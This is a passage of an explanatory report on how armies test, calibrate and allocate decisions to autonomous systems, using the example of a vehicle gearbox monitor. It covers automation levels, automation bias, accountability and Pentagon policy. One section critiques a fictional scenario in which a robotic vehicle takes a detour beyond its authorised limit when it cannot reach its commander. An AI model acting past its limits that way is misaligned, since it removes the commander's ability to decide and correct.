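The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes NASA's rule that engineers need to qualify a design only once, as long as it does not change. A software update changes the design, but engineers may be able to carry over some earlier evidence if they have good grounds to believe that the update made nothing worse. They can also replay old sensor recordings through the new version to check that it detects the fault it used to miss and still handles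 the other cases correctly.

Trials may not be independent. If drives succeed or fail in batches of ten because they share a route and a day's weather, 299 drives without a failure provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10% rather than 1%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a long run without failures can reduce confidence. In one example, an assessor starts 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Each success raises her confidence if she is certain that the tests are independent, but if she suspects that failures cluster, the least confidence she can justify rises at first and eventually falls. A very long run without failures might come from an excellent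 system, but the tests might also have been too easy, or the testers might have overlooked failures.

After a failure, the records need to show whether it was a false alarm or a miss. Salako and Muhammad imagine a self-driving car's monitor that makes one error after about 900 billion correct classifications. Roughly 10 billion more correct classifications restore 95% confidence if the analysis ignores the type of error. If it takes the type into account, about 10 trillion are needed, and under weaker assumptions about the monitor no number is enough.

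More detailed records make confidence harder to regain. If a good monitor might almost never miss a fault, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that "an error" occurred cannot draw that conclusion. These are worst-case figures for an extremely demanding target, so an army can't use them to decide how long to test a gearbox monitor, but they show that vague records can make a system look ready for use too soon.

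### Testing beyond the road

For the most dangerous systems, evidence from driving is not enough on its own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that operational results must be combined with evidence from design and verification. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces already do this with explosives, which they accept after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million. Nobody could establish that by testing alone.

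Finding the cause can also reduce the number of drives needed. Suppose an unrepaired monitor's "fit" reports are wrong one time in 20, and a repaired one's are wrong one time in 1,000. If the crew thinks there is a 50% chance the repair worked, it needs 59 correct reports in a row to be 95% sure. If mechanics have reproduced the failure and shown that the new mounting prevents it, the crew might start at 90% and need only 15.

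Mechanics can gather this sort of evidence by injecting faults, or causing them on purpose. They might cut a cable, loosen a sensor or fit a worn gear on a test stand. If the monitor detects the wear in all of 29 independently chosen worn gearboxes, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of such faults. Encountering 29 faults on the road would take about 29,000 drives at a rate of one fault per 1,000 drives. However, a gear that a mechanic has filed down may not vibrate like one that has worn naturally.

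Engineers can simulate thousands of cold mornings without waiting for winter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a simulation may allow sufficient testing of a complete system if engineers are highly confident that it is realistic. Sparrow and colleagues want engineers to search simulations for conditions in which a machine makes bad decisions, because an advanced system faces too many combinations of conditions to sample and nobody knows how common each one is. But a simulated gearbox wears out only in ways its programmers thought of, so the unit still has to compare it with real recordings.

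Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program follows a stated rule for every input the proof covers. For example, engineers might prove that the software can never display "fit" without a vibration reading from the past minute. Test drives could not establish that for certain, however many were run. But the proof would not show that the reading was accurate, or that one minute was the right limit.

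### When a monitor states its own confidence

Instead of "fit", the monitor could display "90% likely to complete 100 kilometres without a gearbox failure". The distance matters, because a gearbox that will survive 100 kilometres may not survive 500. To check the figure, the unit collects all the reports that stated 90% and counts how many turned out to be right. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

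| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 90% | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| 99% | 400 | 380 | 95% |

If the monitor's 90% confidence were accurate, about 180 of 200 reports at that level would be right, and chance would usually keep the number between 172 and 188. The actual number was 158, well outside that range. Reports at 99% confidence were wrong about 5% of the time instead of 1%. The monitor is therefore overconfident in the reports that crews are most likely to act on.

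The unit should check engines and gearboxes separately, since overconfidence about one can cancel out underconfidence about the other. It also needs the results for vehicles that stayed in the yard. If crews drive only the vehicles that sound healthy, the monitor will look more accurate than it is.

Even accurate percentages can be useless. If 999 of every 1,000 vehicles are fit, a monitor that displays "99.9%" for every vehicle is accurate across the fleet but doesn't show which vehicle is unfit. The crew also needs the percentage to fall when a vehicle's gearbox is worn.

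How people respond to such figures is less clear. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, imagines an unmanned vehicle that tells its operator how likely it is to escape a pursuer. He notes that much of the work on making machines easier to understand treats trust only informally, so nobody knows how its methods would affect trust in practice.

More information does not always help. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with the help of a planning program. They performed best when the program gave a reason for each route change, such as dense fog. Also showing when the program had received the information could have helped them judge whether the fog report was out of date, but information overload and complacency reduced the benefit.

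### Does it help to let users adjust the output?

People may accept an imperfect system more readily if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, and were told that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

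In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10. People seemed to want some control over the forecasts, but how much they had seemed to matter little to them.

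A third study tested whether this lasted after people had seen the model's errors. After a first round of forecasts, participants learned how far off they had been and chose a method for the second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

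The small gap between the first two methods could easily be due to chance, and participants had chosen their own methods. The first round is a better test of whether adjustment helps, because Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the methods at random. In that round, the unadjusted model did about as well as the model participants could adjust within limits, and significantly better than the one they could adjust freely.

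Decisions improved because more people used a model that was more accurate than they were, not because their adjustments made the forecasts better. Participants who could adjust the model also thought more highly of it relative to themselves than those who could not, although the model was the same. If a monitor is worse than the crew's mechanic, letting users adjust it would lead more of them to rely on bad advice.

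Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may help when people have information the algorithm lacks. A driver who hears grinding that no sensor can detect should be able to completely reject a report that the vehicle is fit to drive. If she could adjust the report by only two percentage points, she would feel some control but still be in the same vehicle.

### Learning a system's limits in training

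Training exercises let crews discover a machine's weaknesses before they depend on it. In 2020, the US Army tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson in Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how twelve soldiers trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles. Four crewed armoured vehicles designed to control the robots, and the other eight operated the robots and their guns.

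Four robot crews each took part in seven live-fire engagements, worth up to 100 points each. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 in total, and the fourth, the least experienced, scored 299. But on a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average and gunners rated it at 3.50, both below the neutral score of 4.

These results are compatible because the soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the autonomous functions worked. In discussions after the exercises, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. The systems were unfinished, had technical faults and did not always show what had gone wrong. The robots also had to drive slowly in autonomous mode.

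This low trust may have been well calibrated, but Brewer and colleagues give no reliability figures for the autonomous functions to compare it with. The gunners saw problems with the autonomous driving although they had never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, people in an exercise can form opinions of a machine from what others think of it, without any evidence of their own.

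Vehicle crews could avoid this by testing the monitor directly in an exercise. Instructors could plant faults in some of twenty vehicles, have the crews use the monitor's reports to decide which to drive, and then open the gearboxes to check. In an afternoon, crews would see errors they might not otherwise encounter for years. Instructors would also have to remind them how rare real faults are.

### Checking the developer's account

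Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the monitor, who may want to sell it or avoid blame. An independent assessor can check their account. Hobbs and colleagues describe certification as an audit in which an authority reviews the evidence that a design is ready for use. They also distinguish a technology's supporters from the operators who must decide how far to use it. An audit does little for a crew if the findings stay with the developer, as the Osprey's risk assessments too often stayed with the programme office.

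The assessor needs the complete test records, because a developer can mislead with true results. Suppose that a monitor fails 1% of the time, and its developer runs ten separate series of 299 trials. Each series has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will:

1 − (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the developer publishes only the series without failures, its claim of 95% confidence will be false, even though the results it reports are accurate. An assessor who sees all 2,990 trials will find about 30 failures. She should also choose some of the test conditions herself, because a developer who knows that the monitor performs poorly in the cold could test it only in warm weather and still provide complete, accurate records.

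## Which decisions should people keep, and which can a machine take?

Once a monitor has passed its tests, the army still has to decide what the monitor may do. It could display the engine's temperature and let the crew decide how to respond, or it could shut the engine down without the crew's approval. Decision allocation means assigning each decision, or part of one, to a person or a machine. Engineers have been devising schemes for it since the 1950s.

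### Lists, levels and stages

In 1951 a group advising on American air traffic control, led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it. Under this approach, a designer gives each task to whichever does it better.

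Parts of the list are out of date, since a sensor can now detect bearing wear that no mechanic could hear. But Fitts's group was comparing people with the machines of its day, so the list could be updated. A harder problem is that a good decision depends on information as well as ability. The monitor may assess an engine better than the driver does, but it has no data about an ambush on the road ahead.

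The list also assigns each task entirely to either a person or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes the divisions in between using ten levels of automation, defined by how much of a task the machine does before a person must act or may intervene. The table applies a later, simpler version of these levels to an overheating engine.

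| Level | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the crew decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as driving on, slowing down or stopping |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Shuts the engine down if the crew approves |
| 6 | Shuts it down unless the crew objects within a set time |
| 7 | Shuts it down, then informs the crew |
| 8 | Shuts it down, and informs the crew only if asked |
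| 9 | Shuts it down, and informs the crew only if the software selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts without any reference to the crew |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because when a crew is too busy to answer, the system leaves the engine running at level 5 but shuts it down at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, pointed out that a machine can do most of one part of a task and little of another. They divided tasks into four stages and let designers set a level for each. Designers should first consider how a setting will affect people, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and their skills. They should then consider the machine's reliability and the cost of a wrong decision. For the vehicle, the result might look like this:

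| Stage | The monitor's part | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gathering information** | Records temperature, vibration and oil pressure | High | A driver cannot watch every sensor |
| **Analysing it** | Diagnoses a worn bearing | High, with the readings on display | The crew cannot hear the wear, but can notice that a reading is missing |
| **Choosing** | Recommends stopping | Medium | The crew knows about the mission and the enemy |
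| **Acting** | Shuts down the engine | Low on operations, high on a test stand | Stopping under fire may cost more than a ruined engine |

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, similarly argue that calling a weapon simply "autonomous" hides which decisions the machine makes. Some precision-guided munitions steer and detonate themselves, but a person picks the target. A Samsung sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but it does not move or fire autonomously.

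Automating the early stages heavily can also take decisions away from people without anyone intending it. If software discards a reading as noise, the crew never gets to decide what to do about it. For example, the pilot of the Osprey that crashed off Yakushima was free to land but never saw the vibration data that might have led him to do so.

### What is left for the person

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left to people after designers have automated everything they can. The operator gets the tasks that were too difficult to program and also has to monitor the machine. Bainbridge cited evidence that when almost nothing happens, even a motivated person cannot monitor effectively for much more than half an hour. Someone who takes over only in emergencies also has little practice at the task. She concluded that the most successful systems, whose operators rarely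 need to step in, may require the most spending on training.

After managing a driver's engine for three years, monitoring software would return control to her when its readings contradicted each other. The problem is hardest then, and her own feel for the engine is weakest.

Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the idea that a machine can replace a person while the rest of the work stays the same. Their paper is called *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". Once the army fits a monitor, the driver has to learn which warnings are usually false, how a dead sensor differs on screen from a cool engine, and what the software does after a restart. These tasks are new, so nobody could have assigned them from a list of the old ones. Dekker and Woods would rather designers ask how people and machines can work together.

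De Winter and Dodou (2014) defend Fitts's list, arguing that it has lasted because it is simple, plausible and widely applicable. Their defence seems fair if the list is read as a description of abilities, but it does not answer the objection from Dekker and Woods.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns the idea of working together into a design method. For each small step of a task, the designer asks who could do it alone, who could do it with help, and what help the other could give. People and machines then need to be able to observe, predict and redirect one another. In the vehicle, the monitor measures vibration but may fail to distinguish a worn gear from a rough road. The driver can see the road but can't measure vibration, so the designer might add a button she can press to mark rough ground, and a display that shows how this changes the diagnosis. A designer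 who had simply assigned diagnosis to the monitor would have had no reason to include the button. But the method takes more design work, and a driver under fire may never press the button.

### What happens when automation fails?

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should help people while it works and leave them worse off when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, placing a system higher if it did more within a stage or took over later stages.

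In the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues analysed, more automation improved routine performance and also seemed to reduce workload, though the evidence for that was less clear. It also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which in the vehicle is the step from "the bearing is overheating" to "stop now". The analysis summarised the experiments by statistical significance, so it is better evidence that the effects exist than of their size.

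Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that these results would hold for experienced people doing complicated work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had not properly tested their claim.

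The crew partly resembles both groups, so the disagreement matters for it. Like the nuclear operators, it has training, written procedures and colleagues to consult. But it has a small screen, little time and no control room full of other instruments. Until someone tests vehicle crews, there is a reasonable case for letting the monitor diagnose freely but being much more careful about letting it choose.

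### When approval means nothing

Automation bias is the weakness of Level 5, the seemingly safe compromise in which the machine proposes and a person approves. The approver may rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

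In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task using accurate gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

Professionals can also trust automation too much. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire in a simulator while the other instruments showed a normal engine. All the pilots who responded to the warning shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered supporting signs that had not been there, so approvers' own accounts of whether they checked may be unreliable.

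A person can therefore approve every decision without actually making any of them. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

Approval rates don't reveal the problem either. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two supervisors each reject 20, so both approve 98%. One supervisor catches 18 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects two good ones. The other rejects 20 at random and will probably catch none of the wrong ones. To tell them apart, the army would have to insert known errors into their work during an exercise and count how many each supervisor catches.

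To approve a machine's decision meaningfully, a person needs evidence from outside the machine, time to examine it, and permission to refuse without being punished for the delay. Time may be the scarcest of these. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command claimed that American forces, aided by AI, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of an operation in early 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people would have been working at once, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on a target, but careful approval at that pace would require many people. Even then, human operators do not always prevent mistakes. Patriot missile crews were involved in shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

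### What ten people in British defence said

In *Trust equals less death* (2024), Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard of the University of Southampton asked people in defence and security when they would hand control to a machine. They held ten online interviews of an hour each over a year, through an unnamed partner organisation. The interviewees included two Army majors, a reservist, a regulator with 23 years in the Air Force, a designer of underwater vehicles, an adviser on gun systems and several specialists in how people work with machines. One interviewee worked in counter-terrorism policing. The researchers sorted the answers into three kinds of trust.

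| Kind of trust | What it involves | Who tended towards it | An interviewee's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | Handing over control completely | Less senior people, mostly in land forces, whose training is to act on orders | "I trust something because I'm told to." |
| **Interactional** | Conditional trust that rises or falls with each use | People in technical, security and intelligence posts | "You flex and work alongside those fallible elements." |
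| **Self-based** | Relying on one's own skill and power to take over | People used to acting on their own judgement, especially pilots | "It's me knowing... the system works." |

Only a minority expressed absolute trust in autonomous systems. The underwater engineer said his trust grew when a vehicle did exactly the same thing in the same conditions, and fell when its behavior varied even slightly. He also admitted he treated his vehicles like sheepdogs and expected some basic intuition from them, although he knew how they were programmed.

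For some people, control was also part of the job's appeal. One analyst said that many aircrew want to fly the aircraft and drop the bombs themselves. They may therefore resist a machine that performs well, even if they don't doubt that it works.

The same analyst thought that if a system reported enemy fighters on a bus and it turned out to be a school bus, trust would be "very hard to rebuild because the consequences are huge". One of the majors said he would stop trusting a fellow commander who repeatedly missed a rendezvous, and would make contingency plans, but that a machine is easier to discard. The other, a helicopter pilot, said he loses trust when something unexpected happens and he can't work out why, because he doesn't know whether it will happen again. The police interviewee wanted users to be told, in their own language, what the system was trying to do and how it might have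 failed.

These answers suggest that finding the cause of a fatal error is necessary to restore trust but may not be enough. However, the analyst's school bus case was hypothetical, and none of the quoted interviewees describes regaining trust in a machine after it had killed the wrong people.

The links between job and kind of trust are also weaker than the table suggests. The Air Force veteran and regulator, not a junior soldier, spoke of trusting because he was told to. Quotations from one of the majors illustrate both absolute and self-based trust. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard acknowledge that people sometimes moved between positions and describe their scheme as illustrative.

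With only ten interviewees, replacing one or two of them could have changed the pattern. Even a random sample of ten would have about a 6% chance of missing a view held by a quarter of the workforce. This sample was not random, since a research director at the partner organisation helped recruit it, and many of the interviewees study, design or regulate machines for a living. The interviews are good evidence that all three attitudes exist in British defence, but they can't show how common each one is.

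Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that designers should not aim for absolute trust, because skilled people in dangerous jobs want to make their own assessments and need to be able to step in. This may be hard to sustain because self-based trust depends on skills that, as Bainbridge argued, people lose when a machine does the work. An army that promises its crews the power to take over therefore also has to give them regular practice without the machine.

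### Who decides, and who must answer?

A person can be answerable for a decision that a machine would make better. Software that monitors bearings may judge their wear better than anybody in the unit, but a court cannot punish it, and it has no duty to explain its decisions. The fleet manager who set the wear limit can answer for that limit, even though the software applies it thousands of times without her involvement. The army could therefore let the software diagnose the bearings and still hold her responsible for the limit.

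This works only if people have some power over what they answer for. Elish (2019) coined "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system he had little control over fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. If an army orders a corporal to approve 700 recommendations in a shift, it can blame the corporal for the errors, but the approvals add no human judgement to the decisions.

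Holding people accountable for their decisions may improve them when people can check the machine. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation bias errors than the others. An interview with a superior may therefore be useful, provided the approver had a way to check the machine.

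Machines that keep learning after the army fields them make responsibility harder to assign. As Homeland Security News Wire points out, testers can test a fixed system in known scenarios before anyone uses it, but an adaptive one may change in response to conditions they never tried. An enemy could also feed it misleading data. It would be unfair to hold a commander who relied on the original test results responsible for behaviour that developed later. One solution is to stop the system from learning in the field and test each new version before release.

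### Should people keep the decision to kill?

The case for reserving lethal decisions to people rests partly on the difficulty of holding anybody accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. Human Rights Watch (2023) raises this objection along with ethical, legal and security ones. Many opponents also believe that nobody should die because of a calculation that no human has considered. Others worry that weapons reacting to one another could escalate a conflict before any government has decided to.

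People make terrible mistakes too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgement, but it starts from a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos's platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot could in principle follow the laws of war more closely than soldiers do, because it feels neither fear nor anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. There may also be no time to ask a person about an incoming missile, or no way to reach anyone if the enemy is jamming the radio.

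Some weapons already seem to have operated without a person in the loop. Homeland Security News Wire describes a report from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones, cut off from communications, to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The first account came from a drone developer and the second from the opposing army, so neither is independent evidence.

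Better performance could answer the objection that machines perform too poorly to be trusted with killing, but not the objection that machines should not kill at all. Evidence of good performance is also hard to get, because an enemy who changes camouflage can make thousands of successful trials unrepresentative.

The case for letting a machine decide is therefore strongest in missile defence, where the target is hard to mistake and waiting is fatal. It is much weaker when the decision is whether a man on a road is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Between these cases, people often disagree about which human decision counts. For example, an officer who sends ten drones into a valley makes an important decision, even if he does not know whom they will kill.

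Firlej and Taeihagh note that the US Department of Transportation stopped assuming that automated vehicles need human control, while the Pentagon kept its commitment to human judgement over force. The two cases differ in that a weapon that kills someone may have done what its makers intended, while a self-driving car that does so has failed at its task.

### American policy in late 2026

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

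The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. When the 2023 version came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack. The people who use the weapons remain accountable. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorise, direct or operate them must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

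Firlej and Taeihagh help to explain how this can count as human control by distinguishing direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can rely on its performance. The directive uses both. Human Rights Watch considers the result inadequate, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations want international regulation or a ban.

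On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. CSIS wants a wider definition that treats the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would address a weakness that the four stages make easy to see: software that chooses the targets can shape a strike as much as a drone does, even if a person presses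 the button.

Suppliers have also tried to set limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

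It is also unclear how closely developers follow existing principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, which are non-binding guidance. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and a commander cannot exercise much judgement over a weapon if nobody is tracking how it performs. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, however, and ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects.

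### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a different way to describe the human role, in response to "meaningful human control", a popular but loosely defined standard in debates about autonomous weapons. Under most versions of that standard, operators must understand the weapon and have the time and means to intervene, the weapon must be predictable, and somebody must be accountable for it throughout its life.

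Hepworth and colleagues argue that this standard requires too much supervision. Constant oversight depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They would instead treat the machine somewhat like a subordinate under mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk and leaves the method to the subordinate. In their view, the commander needs only enough confidence in the machine to delegate within fixed bounds. They do not claim that a machine can share the mutual trust that mission command normally requires.

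They illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes: one fast but exposed, one partly covered, and one slow but well hidden. He picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do.

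The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this to the commander, an example of deferral (passing a case to a person). The message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it when he finally hears, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

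Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and a good human driver would probably have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded its limit just when nobody could stop it, and the commander's approval came too late to be a decision. If the detour had led through a minefield the commander knew about, the same behaviour would have looked like a machine ignoring its orders. The story contains no such case, and because it is fiction, it can't show how often a real machine would interpret its orders correctly.

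The proposal also places part of the accountability on the military unit as a whole. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no real gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's use. The chain shows whose decisions to examine, but if every person in it made a small and reasonable choice, it may still be unclear who should answer for the result.

The idea is most useful because, before the machine sets off, the commander has to state his purpose, put numbers on his limits and decide when the machine must report back. The fallen tree shows that he should also specify what it must do if nobody replies. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot carry out an attack as its operators intended has had to seek further instructions or stop since 2012. Stopping is a sensible default for a missile, but it could kill a wounded soldier on his way to hospital,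 or a crew under fire whose monitor has just shut down the engine.

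## How can the line be set in a particular case?

The levels and stages of automation show how a crew and a monitor could share a task, but someone still has to choose an arrangement for each vehicle. The unit can start by listing the decisions separately. For each one, it can ask whether a person or the machine is more accurate on this kind of case, how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, what harm each error could do, and whether a person could detect the machine's mistake.

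| | Diagnosing a worn bearing | Shutting down the engine on the road | Ordering a spare gearbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is more accurate?** | The monitor | The monitor on the engine, the crew on the danger of stopping | The monitor |
| **How much time is there?** | Hours | Seconds or minutes | Days |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | Yes, mechanics can look again | The engine will restart, but the crew cannot get back minutes lost under fire | Yes, by cancelling the order |
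| **Which error costs more?** | Missing the wear | It depends on the enemy | Having no spare to fit |
| **Could a person detect a mistake?** | Only by opening the gearbox | Often | Yes, from the stores list |
| **Who decides?** | The monitor, while mechanics open a few gearboxes as a check | The crew, on the monitor's advice | The monitor, but a clerk can cancel |

Accuracy has to be measured on the kind of case in question, since a monitor that diagnoses faults better than mechanics across the whole fleet may do worse on newly fitted gearboxes. Accuracy matters less when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, so even a mediocre monitor could order spares. If nobody can recognise a wrong diagnosis without opening the gearbox, asking a person to approve each one only adds delay.

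Units rarely have good figures when they first fit a system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safe way to collect them, in which the system decides what it would do but does not act. NASA used this method to introduce AEGIS, software that picks scientific targets for a Mars rover. In the vehicle workshop, mechanics should write down their own diagnosis before they see the monitor's, so that the comparison is fair.

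### When should a crew act on a warning?

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *c* the cost of an unnecessary stop, and *L* the loss that a necessary stop avoids, after subtracting the cost of stopping. On average, stopping gains *pL* and costs (1 − *p*)*c*. The crew should therefore stop when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

In the earlier invented example, a warning was true about 4.5% of the time. Stopping is then right whenever *L* is more than about 21 times *c*, because 0.955 / 0.045 ≈ 21. The same warning can call for different responses in different places, as these invented costs show:

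| Situation | *c* | *L* | Stop if *p* exceeds | Response to a 4.5% warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ground, mechanics nearby | 1 | 10 | 9.1% | Drive on |
| Long road march, recovery a day away | 1 | 50 | 2.0% | Stop |
| Vehicle under fire | 100 | 50 | 67% | Drive on |
| Aircraft close to an airfield | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Land |

A warning that is usually false can still be worth obeying, because the rare true one may prevent a large loss. If crews on the long road march obey 100 such warnings, they make about 95 or 96 unnecessary stops and lose 1 unit on each. The other four or five stops save about 225 units in total. Most crews will see only the unnecessary stops, since they may never get a true warning.

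The crew may also be able to check the warning before deciding. In the earlier example, a matching warning from a second, independent sensor raised the chance of a fault to about 69%. If that sensor gives no warning, the chance falls to about 0.25%. The threshold on the road march is 2%, so the crew should stop in the first case and drive on in the second. A check is worth making if its result could change the decision and it is far less disruptive than stopping. It must also be one that would usually reveal a real fault, unlike the oil readings that reassured the crew of Gundam 22.

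### Should the crew follow a fixed rule?

Few crews could do this calculation with a warning light on and people demanding answers over the radio. Someone in an office can do it beforehand from the whole fleet's records. The crew relies mainly on its own memory, in which nearly every warning was false, and it wants to finish the mission. A fixed rule also helps a junior crew member who thinks the vehicle should stop but does not want to argue with the commander, and it protects the crew from blame for stopping.

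Yet a fixed rule can do great harm in situations its writer did not have in mind. Suppose the rule is to stop for every warning, and 99 warnings in 100 come on an ordinary road march while the other comes under fire. By the table's figures, stopping gains an average of 1.3 units on the march and loses 93 under fire, so the rule gains about 35 units over 100 warnings. Crews that always drove on under fire would gain more than that even if they obeyed only three in ten of the ordinary warnings and wrongly ignored the rest.

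The result depends on how common the exceptions are. If only one warning in 1,000 came while a crew was under fire, crews using their own judgement would need to obey about 93% of the ordinary warnings to do as well as the rule. Discretion is also more useful when crews have information that the rule's author lacked, such as a grinding noise or an approaching storm.

An army can get much of the benefit of both by writing the main exception into the rule, so that a crew must stop for the warning unless it is under fire. The crew then has to judge whether it is under fire, which is much easier than judging whether a bearing will last. Nobody can foresee every exception. American civil aviation law allows for this by letting a pilot break a flight rule as far as an emergency requires, though the authorities may ask for a written report afterwards.

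### When should the machine pass a case to a person?

A similar calculation applies to deferral. The machine should pass a case to a person when:

the person's expected loss + the cost of delay < the machine's expected loss

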